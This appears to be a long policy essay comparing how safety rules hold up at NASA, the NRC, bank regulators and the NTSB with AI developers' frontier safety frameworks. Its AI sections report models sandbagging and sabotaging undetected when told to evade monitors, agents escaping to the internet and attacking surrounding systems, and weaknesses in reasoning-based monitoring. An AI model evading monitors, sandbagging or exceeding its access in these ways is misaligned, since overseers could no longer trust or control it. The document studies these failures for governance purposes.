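The failures also give an incomplete picture of the law. Regulators told GAO that banks hold extra capital to stay clear of the triggers, and banks that avoided trouble this way are not among the 569. However, the abstract of *Fixing prompt corrective action* reports that studies of the crisis found higher average loss rates than before the law, though this comparison cannot easily separate the rule's effect from the severity of the crisis.

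### Which features made the rules hold

The clearest contrast is between Mulloy and the NRC's regional administrators. Mulloy was responsible for having the boosters ready, so enforcing the constraint would have stopped his own program. A regional administrator loses nothing when a reactor shuts down. The plant also has to prove that it is safe to operate, whereas at NASA the Thiokol engineers who opposed Challenger's launch had to prove that it was unsafe.

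Requiring a new decision each time is not enough, since Mulloy made one before every flight. The NRC also asks about earlier instances of the same fault, which makes a sixth waiver harder to justify than a first. Its decisions are public, whereas Mulloy's superiors did not know there was anything to question. A precise condition for lifting the rule probably helps too. The 1980 letter required only a "sufficient rationale," which a capable engineering team can nearly always produce.

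The comparison is somewhat unfair to NASA, because enforcing the constraint would have grounded every shuttle, while shutting one reactor for a few days is a modest loss to an industry with more than 90. The NRC's rules might hold less well if enforcing each one threatened the whole industry. Banking provides some evidence that a written default helps even under high pressure. Federal regulators told GAO that the 1991 law strengthened state officials who had to close banks while others pressed them to wait. *Safety frameworks* at AI companies lack the NRC's main advantage, because the developer that wants to release a model usually also judges whether the model has met the criterion.

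### What if the rule is wrong?

People who write a rule in advance know less than the people who later apply it, and they sometimes choose the wrong thing to measure. NASA placed a launch constraint on the shuttle booster's nozzle joint, but Challenger was destroyed after a field joint failed. Congress required regulators to intervene in troubled banks based on their capital, which falls late in a bank's decline. Binding decision-makers to an old rule can mean ignoring the best information available, and the problem is worse for a new technology, whose failures nobody has seen yet.

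The usual reply is that an organization can revise its rules freely as long as it does so separately in time from any decision the revision would affect. NRC licensing works roughly this way. A plant that thinks a specification is wrong can apply to amend its license, normally with public notice and time for comment. The NRC can skip the advance notice in an emergency, but not if the plant created the emergency by applying late. If the NRC has rejected a change on technical grounds, the plant may not request a waiver for the same issue. Similarly, in clinical trials, a method that Gordon Lan and David DeMets published in 1983 lets a committee change the number and timing of its looks at the data, provided that the total risk of a false positive stays within the original limit and the changes do not depend on the results.

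At NASA, by contrast, managers revised what counted as acceptable erosion after seeing the latest damage, while they were preparing for the next launch. Any new standard immediately affected whether the shuttle could fly.

This reply persuades me, but it is harder to apply where decisions come quickly. If a company releases a new model every few months, some release is always pending, so there is no neutral time to revise the criteria. The company could instead apply a looser criterion only to models whose testing has not yet begun. A stricter one could apply immediately, since the danger is that people will relax a rule to get past it.

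When revision is kept separate from decisions, it may also never happen. GAO recommended in 2011 that bank regulators consider triggers other than capital, and the regulators generally agreed. That December, the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a body of senior US regulators, described possible changes in a report to Congress, according to CLMR's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Reports to Congress on Prompt Corrective Action* (2011). But the agencies still had not rewritten the triggers when Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank failed in 2023, as the consultancy FedFin complained. Between crises, nobody had an urgent reason to change the rule. A review date in the rule itself would at least have forced regulators to reconsider it while banks were healthy.

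## Have AI developers kept the thresholds they set for themselves?

AI developers have mostly applied the capability thresholds they published, but they have been less consistent in keeping the promises attached to those thresholds. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause training, though no publicly known situation had ever required it to pause. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had crossed the company's highest threshold for hacking ability, and it released the model two days later. OpenAI has stopped training several times since July 2026, but mostly because agents misbehaved.

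### What the frameworks promise

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists both conditions for halting development and procedures for updating the policy among the elements that developers' safety frameworks share, so a developer can undo a halting condition by updating its policy.

| Framework and first version | Trigger | Required action | Who has the final word |
|---|---|---|---|
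| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy (September 2023) | A dangerous capability, such as significantly helping a novice make a biological weapon | Stronger security and misuse protections, and until 2026 a pause if they were not ready | The board, after consulting a trust that elects some directors |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (December 2023) | "High" or "Critical" capability in a tracked area | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development too | Company leadership, with oversight by a board committee |
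| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (May 2024) | Early-warning tests suggest that a model is near a "critical capability level" | A response plan covering security and deployment | Google's internal safety councils |
| Meta, Frontier AI Framework (February 2025) | The model could uniquely enable a listed catastrophe | High risk: no release. Critical risk: stop development | Senior Meta leaders |
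| xAI, Risk Management Framework (draft February 2025, final August 2025) | Scores on tests of harmful answers and dishonesty | Meet the pass mark before release | xAI's management |

Most of these triggers concern what a model *can* do, so an anomaly does not set them off. OpenAI's framework covers capabilities that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. None of its thresholds depended on whether agents had built a message board or scanned a network for open ports. A company could therefore follow its framework and still become used to misbehaving agents.

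xAI's framework is the exception, because it sets numerical limits on behavior. The August 2025 version required a model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about weapons, and to be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK, which checks whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise holds to be true. These limits are easy to check, but a model that lied in 49% of cases would have passed the second one. xAI had promised the finished policy within three months of the February draft. It took six, and released Grok 4 in the meantime.

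Google DeepMind has mostly added to its framework. In February 2025 it added an approach to models that might deceive their overseers, and that September it added a threshold for harmful manipulation. But it has written that its adoption of these measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with its own protections. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's statement that the scheme "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind. The scheme let Anthropic loosen the restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing toward catastrophe.

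Version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy, in October 2024, loosened several commitments. Anthropic lengthened the interval between routine evaluations from three months to six and dropped a promise to define the fourth safety level before training a model at the third. It also allowed itself to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection. If it did so, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. Version 2.1, in March 2025, tightened the policy by adding a higher threshold for biological and other weapons of mass destruction.

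The policy's first serious test came on May 22, 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under the third safety level, ASL-3. In a trial reported in the model's system card, people who used Claude Opus 4 to plan how to acquire a biological weapon scored about 2.5 times as high as people who had only the internet. Anthropic had been able to rule out that earlier models had crossed the threshold. It could not do so for Claude Opus 4, so it activated the safeguards without having established that the model had crossed it.

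Anthropic had to show that the weaker safeguards were enough, which is how a fixed criterion should treat uncertainty. But activating ASL-3 did not test the promise to pause, because the safeguards were ready and the release went ahead. Eight days earlier, version 2.2 had made the ASL-3 security standard easier to meet by no longer requiring Anthropic to protect its models against theft by sophisticated insiders.

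In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dropped the pause commitment. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic also turned some planned safeguards into "industry-wide recommendations," including a demanding security level designed by the research organization RAND. It did not lower any safeguard already in place. To compensate, it promised Risk Reports, which assess overall risk, and a roadmap of safety goals.

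The main reason Anthropic gave was competition. One executive argued that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead," as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. If a careful developer stops while careless ones continue, the world may be no safer, and the careful developer loses its influence over how others behave. Anthropic also cited the lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost.

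People disagree about whether this broke a promise because they disagree about what Anthropic had promised. The person who led the rewrite argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions had warned it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments, but concedes that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it would pause unilaterally. A commenter on the essay replies that the policy read as unconditional and that Anthropic could have stated such a condition directly. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments.

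The commenter has the stronger argument about the 2023 version, whose only stated exception was an extreme emergency. From October 2024 the text did mention rivals, but in the context of lowering safeguards after a specific rival had crossed a specific threshold. Version 3.0 removed the commitment before that had happened.

The thresholds remain in place, and Anthropic still decides whether a model has crossed them. In its *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026), Anthropic treated that model as having reached its lower biology threshold, which concerns known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. In November it judged that a stronger model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not reached the higher threshold, which concerns novel weapons. Mowshowitz agreed with the November decision in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), but doubted that the tests would reveal a sudden jump in ability before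 it happened. The decision on Opus 5.5 was the cautious one, since an error would have led Anthropic to apply some unnecessary safeguards, whereas an error about Mythos 5.2 would put the public at risk.

### When rivals have weaker safeguards

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a clause similar to Anthropic's from 2024. OpenAI may reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable ones. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the reduction would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer." Meta's definition of danger has a similar effect, because a model that only adds to what other models already make possible does not *uniquely* enable anything.

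There is a reasonable argument for such clauses, since a model's refusal to explain how to make a weapon protects few people if anyone can download another model that will. But they let a company judge its safeguards against those of its least careful competitor, so the baseline can drop without any evidence that the danger has fallen. OpenAI must keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, which limits how far it can weaken them, though two companies that each stay slightly above a third could still end up with weak safeguards. OpenAI did not cite the clause when it released its first Critical model.

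### Did the thresholds move as models approached them?

Critics often point to the timing of revisions. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, notes that OpenAI rewrote its framework in April 2025, right before releasing its o3 model. Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before the standard first applied. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026 as models approached or reached the framework's Critical thresholds.

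A revision's timing alone proves little, because some release is always pending. A better test is whether the revision made the pending release easier. Anthropic's May 2025 change did, because it removed a demanding requirement just as Anthropic had to meet it. OpenAI's April 2025 change is less suspicious, because OpenAI rated o3 below High in every tracked area.

OpenAI's 2025 rewrite of its Preparedness Framework loosened some commitments and tightened others. The 2023 version had four risk levels, and OpenAI could release a model only if its score after safeguards was "medium" or lower. The 2025 version kept only High and Critical, and allowed release when safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, which is harder for an outsider to check. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under the framework, and moved nuclear and radiological risks to a list for further research. (It covers manipulation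 again in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote in 2026 to comply with new laws.) It also took the risk of misaligned models inside the company much more seriously in the rewrite. AI Lab Watch, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, called the new version clearly better, but objected that it "isn't much of a commitment" because it did not specify how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work.

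Anthropic said competition was a main reason for dropping the pause, which counts as a sign of normalization under the test that Barkett and colleagues proposed. But Anthropic argued openly for the change and published it, whereas in the threshold drift Vaughan described at NASA, nobody noticed where the changes were leading. The effect on a future decision may be the same, but the remedy differs, because better records would not have stopped people who knew what they were giving up.

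### What the Critical rating required of OpenAI

Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected, important systems without human help, or plan and carry out a novel attack on such targets when given only a general goal. The framework required OpenAI to "halt further development" until it had specified good enough safeguards for such a model. OpenAI also wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached this level.

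On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber ability in an upcoming model, Astra. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. On September 1, its *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating. Astra had built a chain of exploits that took over a computer when its browser opened a file, and another that gave an ordinary user full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on September 3, less than four weeks after the first warning.

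OpenAI deserves some credit for applying a threshold from 2025 without raising it, acting on suspicion before it had proof, and accepting delays. But it did not halt development of Astra altogether. Work that met the new controls continued while OpenAI was still deciding what a Critical model required. OpenAI could reply that the new controls were the missing standard, and that until September the Critical rating was only a possibility. Nobody outside the company can settle this, because the framework, like the shuttle's launch constraint, required a halt without specifying what would end it.

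The rating did lead to substantial safeguards. OpenAI encrypted saved copies of the model, isolated its training more strictly, and required an alignment evaluation before employees could use it. It initially limited the most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers. In tests that tried to trick the models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also rebuilt the hardest ExploitGym tasks as a trap, to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing the task. Sol did so in 56% of tests and Astra in none. These are large improvements, but OpenAI had not published a pass mark in advance, so readers cannot tell whether 91.5% was the target or just the result.

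OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's. When OpenAI told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being detected, and could sometimes carry out sabotage undetected as well. OpenAI released the model anyway, noting that these results came mostly from tests in which it had told Astra to hide its behavior, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol overall.

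There is also some doubt about who was applying the framework. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI says the team remains.

### The 30-minute rule

After the intrusion into Hugging Face, OpenAI adopted rules triggered by what agents do, which it described in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, 2026. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to slower, more expensive automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system flags a concern. If the system identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If the teams cannot conclusively show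 within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

The new rule gives responders the trigger, default and deadline they lacked on June 27. It also reverses the burden of proof, because responders would have had to show that nothing was wrong, whereas in June they could let the evaluation run because nobody had shown that it was dangerous.

But it may not have changed that decision. Someone used to scans from hacking evaluations might sincerely call such an alert false. The rule also depends on the severity rating, since a less severe alert does not start the 30-minute clock. OpenAI planned to define the severity levels separately. Its technical report on the intrusion lists behaviors that may require escalation, including attempts to get around boundaries, unauthorized coordination between agents, and bypassing another company's security. Each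 level will have its own response. During training, for example, OpenAI may contain a model immediately, correct it while training continues, or wait until the next run. If staff gradually rate familiar behavior as less severe, the rule could apply to fewer and fewer events without being changed.

Another weakness is that the monitors rely partly on models' written reasoning. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), research at Anthropic and elsewhere has found that this reasoning does not always reflect a model's actual goals. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the company designs its training to minimize the chance that models learn to lie in their reasoning. The monitors also examine actions, which are harder to disguise.

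OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models the rule covers, which suggests that the company takes the rule seriously. In August the rule covered all use of Astra with tools, as well as training and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as Sol.

OpenAI has since removed some of the human discretion. By November, its system automatically paused work and alerted security staff if a research model reached the internet, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a separate system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop, and that also halts output if Control Room fails. The automatic pause doesn't depend on staff, who can get used to alarms, but people still decide when work resumes.

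### Has a criterion ever stopped anything?

OpenAI's published record contains several real stops in 2026.

| When | What OpenAI stopped | What prompted it | Was there a written criterion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| By July 20 | Employees' access to a long-running model | Failures that its evaluations had missed | None published |
| Two weeks, announced August 18 | Some training of its latest models intended for release | The Hugging Face intrusion and the early evidence about Astra | Only in part |
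| From August 7 | Work on Astra that lacked the new controls | A possible Critical rating | Yes |
| Until August 28 | Its largest planned training run | The same two developments | New security requirements, written during the pause |
| September 20 to October 1 | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | A research model reached the internet | Probably the 30-minute rule |
| September 28 | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Unauthorized behavior | A "bar" with no published pass mark |

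The July case, described in OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), shows that the company could stop without a rule requiring it to. Staff saw new kinds of failure, paused access, and used what they learned to build new evaluations.

The two-week pause in August is weaker evidence that thresholds work than it may appear. In its August 18 post, OpenAI attributed the slowdown to both the intrusion and Astra's abilities, but in its September 1 post it said it had paused for two weeks in response to the intrusion, to allow time to secure its training systems. The pause covered reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks, but not all of OpenAI's training. Without the intrusion, the framework might have produced only the narrower pause of August 7.

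The best evidence that a criterion fixed in advance stopped training comes from September, when monitors caught a research model exploiting a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. In May, a team had seen agents reach the internet, and OpenAI has not described any response. The difference suggests that the company's threshold for alarm had fallen by September, although it was also under intense public scrutiny by then. OpenAI has not said whether the 30-minute deadline forced the decision or whether managers would have stopped anyway.

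The clearest case of a blocked release is GPT-6.1 Astra. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reports that the model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance this persistence against unauthorized behavior. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar." OpenAI announced the decision the day before its annual developer conference, when a new model would have been especially valuable. Beaumont calls this a delay, while Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that OpenAI would not release the model. Either way, staff objected and the company gave up a launch. However, the decision covered only one model, and nobody outside OpenAI can check whether the next one met the same bar.

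On the same day, OpenAI proposed a stricter default. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument that the risk is acceptable, like those that nuclear and aviation companies prepare. A developer without a convincing argument would have to stop the run, even if no alarm had gone off. OpenAI was still working on a framework to put this into practice.

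### A shared limit measured by perplexity

If competition makes companies abandon their own thresholds, one answer is to set thresholds that bind every company. On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026). The limits would rise over time, but a developer could pass each one only after showing that its safeguards were adequate.

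Pachocki suggested perplexity as the yardstick. It measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the correct tokens in a passage the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, its perplexity is

(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

For two tokens with probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the perplexity is 4, as if the model were choosing each time among four equally likely options. A lower number means better prediction. Perplexity takes little compute to calculate and usually falls smoothly as developers train larger models on more text, so a company could predict when its models would reach a limit. A limit set in perplexity would also leave less room for argument than a phrase like "sufficiently minimize."

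Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A limit on perplexity would also push developers toward more reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at carrying out tasks without making it better at predicting text.

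That last objection is serious, because reinforcement learning is also where OpenAI's agents learned to look for ways around their restrictions. American bank regulators used bank capital as a similarly precise trigger, and it tripped too late. Perplexity is also an odd measure of distance from human ability. In *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022), Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues found that people were worse at predicting the next token than even fairly small models of the time, which could do very little else as well as a person. Developers would therefore still need the capability tests in their own frameworks to decide which perplexity corresponds to a dangerous model.

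## What makes an accident board independent, and does it prevent accidents?

AI developers mostly judge for themselves whether a model has crossed a threshold. In transportation, an accident board makes some of the safety judgments that would otherwise be left to companies and their regulator, though usually only after something has gone wrong. The best-known board, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), is independent mainly because Congress placed it outside the Department of Transportation, gave it its own investigators and let it compel evidence. Most organizations eventually do what it recommends, but nobody appears to have measured how many accidents this has prevented. After the midair collision near Washington in January 2025, the NTSB found a danger that the regulator had long accepted, but before the crash it had been unable to make the regulator adopt a relevant safeguard.

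### How an NTSB investigation works

Aircraft operators must notify the NTSB immediately of any accident and of certain serious incidents. For a major accident, investigators travel to the site, secure the wreckage, recover the recorders and interview witnesses. The NTSB usually publishes the basic facts within about a month, without naming a cause. It may hold a public hearing, and it releases its evidence in a public docket. Finally, in the most important cases only, the board's members vote on the findings, the probable cause and the recommendations. In 2025 they adopted 18 reports themselves and delegated 1,418 to staff, according to the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*.

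The NTSB began in 1967 as part of the Department of Transportation. Congress made it a separate agency in 1974, reasoning that an agency could investigate properly only if it was "totally separate and independent" from every other. The department regulates transportation, so an accident may expose the department's own mistakes. The separation also guards against habituation, because NTSB investigators are not judging their own earlier decisions, as a regulator would be if it had approved a practice for years.

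The NTSB is less independent of the White House. The president nominates its five members, and in 2025 President Trump dismissed the vice chairman, Alvin Brown, before his term ended. The NTSB's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) lists four members, two of whom were serving on expired terms. The law allows this until a successor arrives.

The NTSB can subpoena documents and testimony, and federal courts enforce its subpoenas. This power is useful even when nobody is hiding anything, because people who have come to think a signal is unimportant may not think to mention it.

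Investigators also need people who know the equipment. The NTSB therefore admits "parties," such as the airline, the manufacturer and the unions, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) takes part by law. Their specialists help gather and check facts and may propose findings, but do not take part in the NTSB's analysis. Lawyers and insurers cannot represent the parties. Some of the specialists could be habituated to the practice under investigation, since they may have helped to accept it. The main protection is that a pilots' union, an airline and the FAA seldom have the same interests, so each can challenge the others' account. The NTSB can also expel a party, as it did with Tesla in 2018 for releasing information during the investigation of a fatal crash. Still, a RAND review that the NTSB commissioned in the late 1990s warned that parties expecting lawsuits had a conflict of interest,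 and recommended that the board use more outside experts.

The NTSB names a probable cause but does not decide who is legally liable, and federal law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages. Witnesses can therefore speak somewhat more freely. Investigators can also examine practices that broke no rule. This matters because habituated people often follow the rules, as NASA's managers did before the loss of Challenger.

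The board then publishes its recommendations. The Department of Transportation must reply to each one in writing within 90 days, saying whether it will carry out the recommendation. NTSB staff evaluate the replies, board members approve a classification such as "acceptable" or "unacceptable," and the result appears in a public database. Even if an agency gets used to a hazard, its dated refusals remain on record. The NTSB cannot regulate or penalize anyone, so it can do little more than keep that record and campaign.

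### Do organizations follow the recommendations?

The NTSB reports that recipients carried out 82% of the more than 13,000 recommendations it has closed. That rate is high for a body that cannot enforce its recommendations, but it probably overstates the board's success. It excludes open recommendations, and those that recipients resist are likely to stay open longest. It also counts a revised manual the same as a new national requirement, and the NTSB itself decides which responses are good enough.

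Regulators are harder to persuade than other recipients. In 2025 the NTSB closed 113 recommendations as acceptable and 12 as unacceptable, but the figures for the FAA were 9 and 6. Another 60 recommendations to the FAA were still open at the end of the year with responses that the NTSB considered unacceptable. There were 197 such recommendations across the federal transportation agencies and the Coast Guard. One year is a small sample, and recommendations to regulators often require new rules, which take years and impose costs on other people.

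On September 30, 2025, the NTSB had 1,143 open recommendations. At the average rate of 188 successful closures a year between 2021 and 2025, clearing them would take about six years. The backlog is also growing. Counting each recipient separately, the NTSB issued 302 recommendations in 2025 and closed 125. Some recommendations take far longer. After a 1969 crash in Connecticut, the NTSB began to press for automatic controls that stop trains before they collide. American railroads finished installing them on the required lines in 2020.

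When a recipient makes clear that it will not act, the NTSB eventually closes the recommendation and marks the response unacceptable. In 2025 it did this with three recommendations from 2019 on air tours and similar commercial flights, although it wrote that it remained concerned about the risk to passengers. The refusal stays on the public record, but the recommendation is no longer listed as open.

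These figures don't measure how many accidents the NTSB has prevented. No study appears to isolate an accident board's effect on accident rates. Such a study would be difficult because flying became much safer over the same decades through better engines, navigation and training, only some of which the NTSB had called for. The NTSB's chairwoman, Jennifer Homendy, acknowledges in the annual report that the agency's impact is hard to quantify because its successes are things that did not happen.

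### The collision over the Potomac

At 8:48 p.m. on January 29, 2025, American Airlines flight 5342 and an Army Black Hawk helicopter collided about 278 feet above sea level. The flight, a regional jet from Wichita, was approaching Reagan National Airport. The helicopter was following the Potomac River south on a pilot's annual evaluation flight. All 64 people on the jet and all three on the helicopter died.

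The controller had asked the jet's crew to land on runway 33, whose approach path ran close to the helicopter route. He told the helicopter crew that the jet was circling to that runway, but the word "circling" did not come through on their radio. The helicopter's instructor pilot said he had the jet in sight and asked for "visual separation," which makes a pilot responsible for seeing and avoiding another aircraft. The controller agreed. Five airplanes were approaching from the south in the dark, and the NTSB concluded that the instructor had not positively identified the jet among them. About 20 seconds before impact, the controller told the crew to pass behind the jet. Someone in the helicopter pressed a transmit switch for 0.8 seconds at that moment and blocked the instruction.

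The controller was handling helicopters and airplanes together, with 12 aircraft at the peak. Homendy (2026), in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, explained that because visual separation had repeatedly worked, controllers found it harder to notice when it was failing. The same thing had happened to the whole organization. In *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the NTSB found a "gradual normalization" of visual separation as the main way of keeping helicopters and airplanes apart near the airport.

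Warnings had accumulated for years in separate databases.

| Record | Period | What it contained |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary reports by airline pilots | February 2020 to October 2024 | 85 close calls between helicopters and airplanes |
| Automatic instructions to pilots to avoid a collision | April 2023 to March 2025 | About 15 a month within 10 nautical miles of the airport |
| Radar tracks on two helicopter routes | 2018 to 2025 | 5.6 passes a month within 500 feet of an arriving or departing airplane |
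| FAA system for detecting risky traffic | October 2021 to December 2024 | 390 passes a month within 1 nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically |

The last figure amounts to about 15,000 passes, but many may have been safe because the pilots saw each other and kept clear. The 500-foot passes are more alarming. The FAA had access to most of this information but missed the danger. Its automated system produced 874 preliminary reports for the area between June 2022 and May 2025, and reviewers classified none as a near midair collision. They mostly checked whether anyone had broken a regulation and, as at NASA, mistook compliance for evidence of safety.

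Some people still recognized the risk but did not have the authority to remove it. After a near miss at the same location in 2013, a working group recommended removing or relocating the helicopter route, but the FAA declined (Versprille, 2026, *NTSB Cites 'Systemic' Flaws in Deadly D.C. Mid-Air Collision*). Tower staff later marked the collision site as a hotspot and proposed changes to the charts, but the FAA's air traffic organization resisted.

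Others never received the warnings. The Army did not participate in the main system for sharing flight safety data, and helicopter crews often did not know that they had triggered a collision alarm in an airliner. One operator changed its procedures as soon as it found out. The FAA also had no standard measure of when two aircraft were too close, so it is hard to say whether its threshold for concern had risen or it had never set one. The NTSB has recommended an objective definition of a close encounter and a public database of them, which would provide a fixed reference.

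### The recommendations the FAA had refused

The NTSB had argued for years that pilots should be able to see nearby traffic on a cockpit display. Aircraft in busy airspace must normally broadcast their position through a system called ADS-B Out. ADS-B In lets pilots receive these broadcasts, but the FAA has not required it. The NTSB objected in February 2008, when the FAA was planning to mandate only ADS-B Out. Congress told the FAA in 2012 to start writing a requirement for ADS-B In, then withdrew the instruction in 2018. After a midair collision in Alaska, the NTSB asked the FAA in 2021 to require ADS-B In on air tours and some other commercial flights. The FAA refused in 2023 and again on November 6, 2024, twelve weeks before the Washington collision.

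The jet's crew did not detect the helicopter until about one second before impact. In a simulation that the NTSB (2026) described in a news release, ADS-B In would have alerted them 59 seconds before impact and again at 35 seconds. This is strong evidence for the equipment, although a simulated alert does not prove that the pilots would have found the helicopter and avoided it. The 2021 recommendations would not have helped, because they did not cover airliners. The broader requirement the NTSB favored in 2008 probably would have helped.

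The FAA's answer to another recommendation shows why tracking replies is not enough. After two midair collisions in 2015, the NTSB asked the FAA to use them as case studies in controller training. The FAA declined but said it was teaching controllers "threat and error management," a method for spotting and reducing risks. When investigators interviewed the controllers at Reagan National in 2025, none knew the term.

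### From findings to law

On March 11, 2025, before finishing its final report, the NTSB issued two urgent recommendations about the helicopter route. The FAA had already restricted flights after the collision, and three days after the recommendations it removed the dangerous stretch of the route from its charts. The 67 deaths probably influenced that decision more than the NTSB's request did, since the FAA had turned down a similar proposal after 2013.

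The NTSB held a three-day hearing that summer, and on January 27, 2026, its members adopted 74 findings and 50 recommendations, including 33 to the FAA and eight to the Army. Their statement of probable cause first listed the FAA's placement of the route and its failure to review the route or act on warnings, and later listed the helicopter crew's failure to keep clear of the jet. Investigators focused on blame might easily have reversed that order.

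Because the NTSB cannot impose its recommendations, the dispute moved to Congress. The Senate passed the ROTOR Act in December 2025, but it stalled in the House, where committee leaders introduced their own ALERT Act and said it would address all 50 recommendations. On February 26, Homendy, Graham and colleagues (2026) wrote to them that the NTSB could not support the ALERT Act. They said it did not address all the recommendations, partly because it would not require ADS-B In wherever aircraft must use ADS-B Out. The committees rewrote the bill, and a month after the letter, the NTSB said in its *Statement from the National Transportation Safety Board* (2026) that the new text would address its recommendations.

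The House passed the revised bill, but the two chambers still had to reconcile their versions. In July the NTSB was pressing them to do so (Ryan, 2026, *NTSB Presses Congress for DCA Safety Bill*). On November 17 they agreed on the civil provisions, including ADS-B In, but not on the military ones (Walsh, 2026, *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate*). They announced a full agreement on December 7. Routine and training military flights would no longer qualify for the exemption that lets aircraft fly without broadcasting their position (Senate Commerce Committee, 2026, *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT*). Lawmakers expected to attach the measure to a year-end package, but neither chamber had voted on it yet (ABC News, 2026, *Congress ready to vote on aviation safety reforms*).

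The NTSB's public refusal to endorse the first House bill seems to have had some effect, because lawmakers could no longer claim that the bill carried out the board's advice. The victims' families also lobbied hard, so the NTSB does not deserve all the credit. Agreement took more than ten months, even with a detailed report, 67 deaths and support in both parties.

### Boards on a weaker footing

Three other American boards lacked some of the NTSB's advantages.

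| Board | Who created it | Access to evidence | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTSB | Congress | Subpoenas | Permanent staff track replies |
| Chemical Safety Board | Congress | Subpoenas | Permanent staff track replies |
| Cyber Safety Review Board | The president, by executive order | Voluntary cooperation | No power to require replies |
| Columbia Accident Investigation Board | NASA | NASA's cooperation | A separate task group |

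Congress created the Chemical Safety Board in 1990 to investigate industrial chemical accidents, modeling it on the NTSB. It has about a tenth of the NTSB's budget and a few dozen employees. The 1990 law required the board to write a rule making companies report accidents, but it did so only in 2020, after a federal court ordered it to. Until then it had to rely largely on the news and on reports to other agencies, which is a poor way to notice small events.

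President Trump repeatedly proposed abolishing the board in his first-term budgets, but Congress kept funding it. In 2025 his administration again proposed closing it, arguing that it duplicated the work of the Environmental Protection Agency and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration. Those agencies regulate chemical plants, so if they took over the investigations, they would sometimes have to examine their own decisions. Congress tried to prevent this conflict in transportation in 1974. A board created by law is harder to abolish than one created by the president, but repeated attempts may still discourage experienced investigators from joining it.

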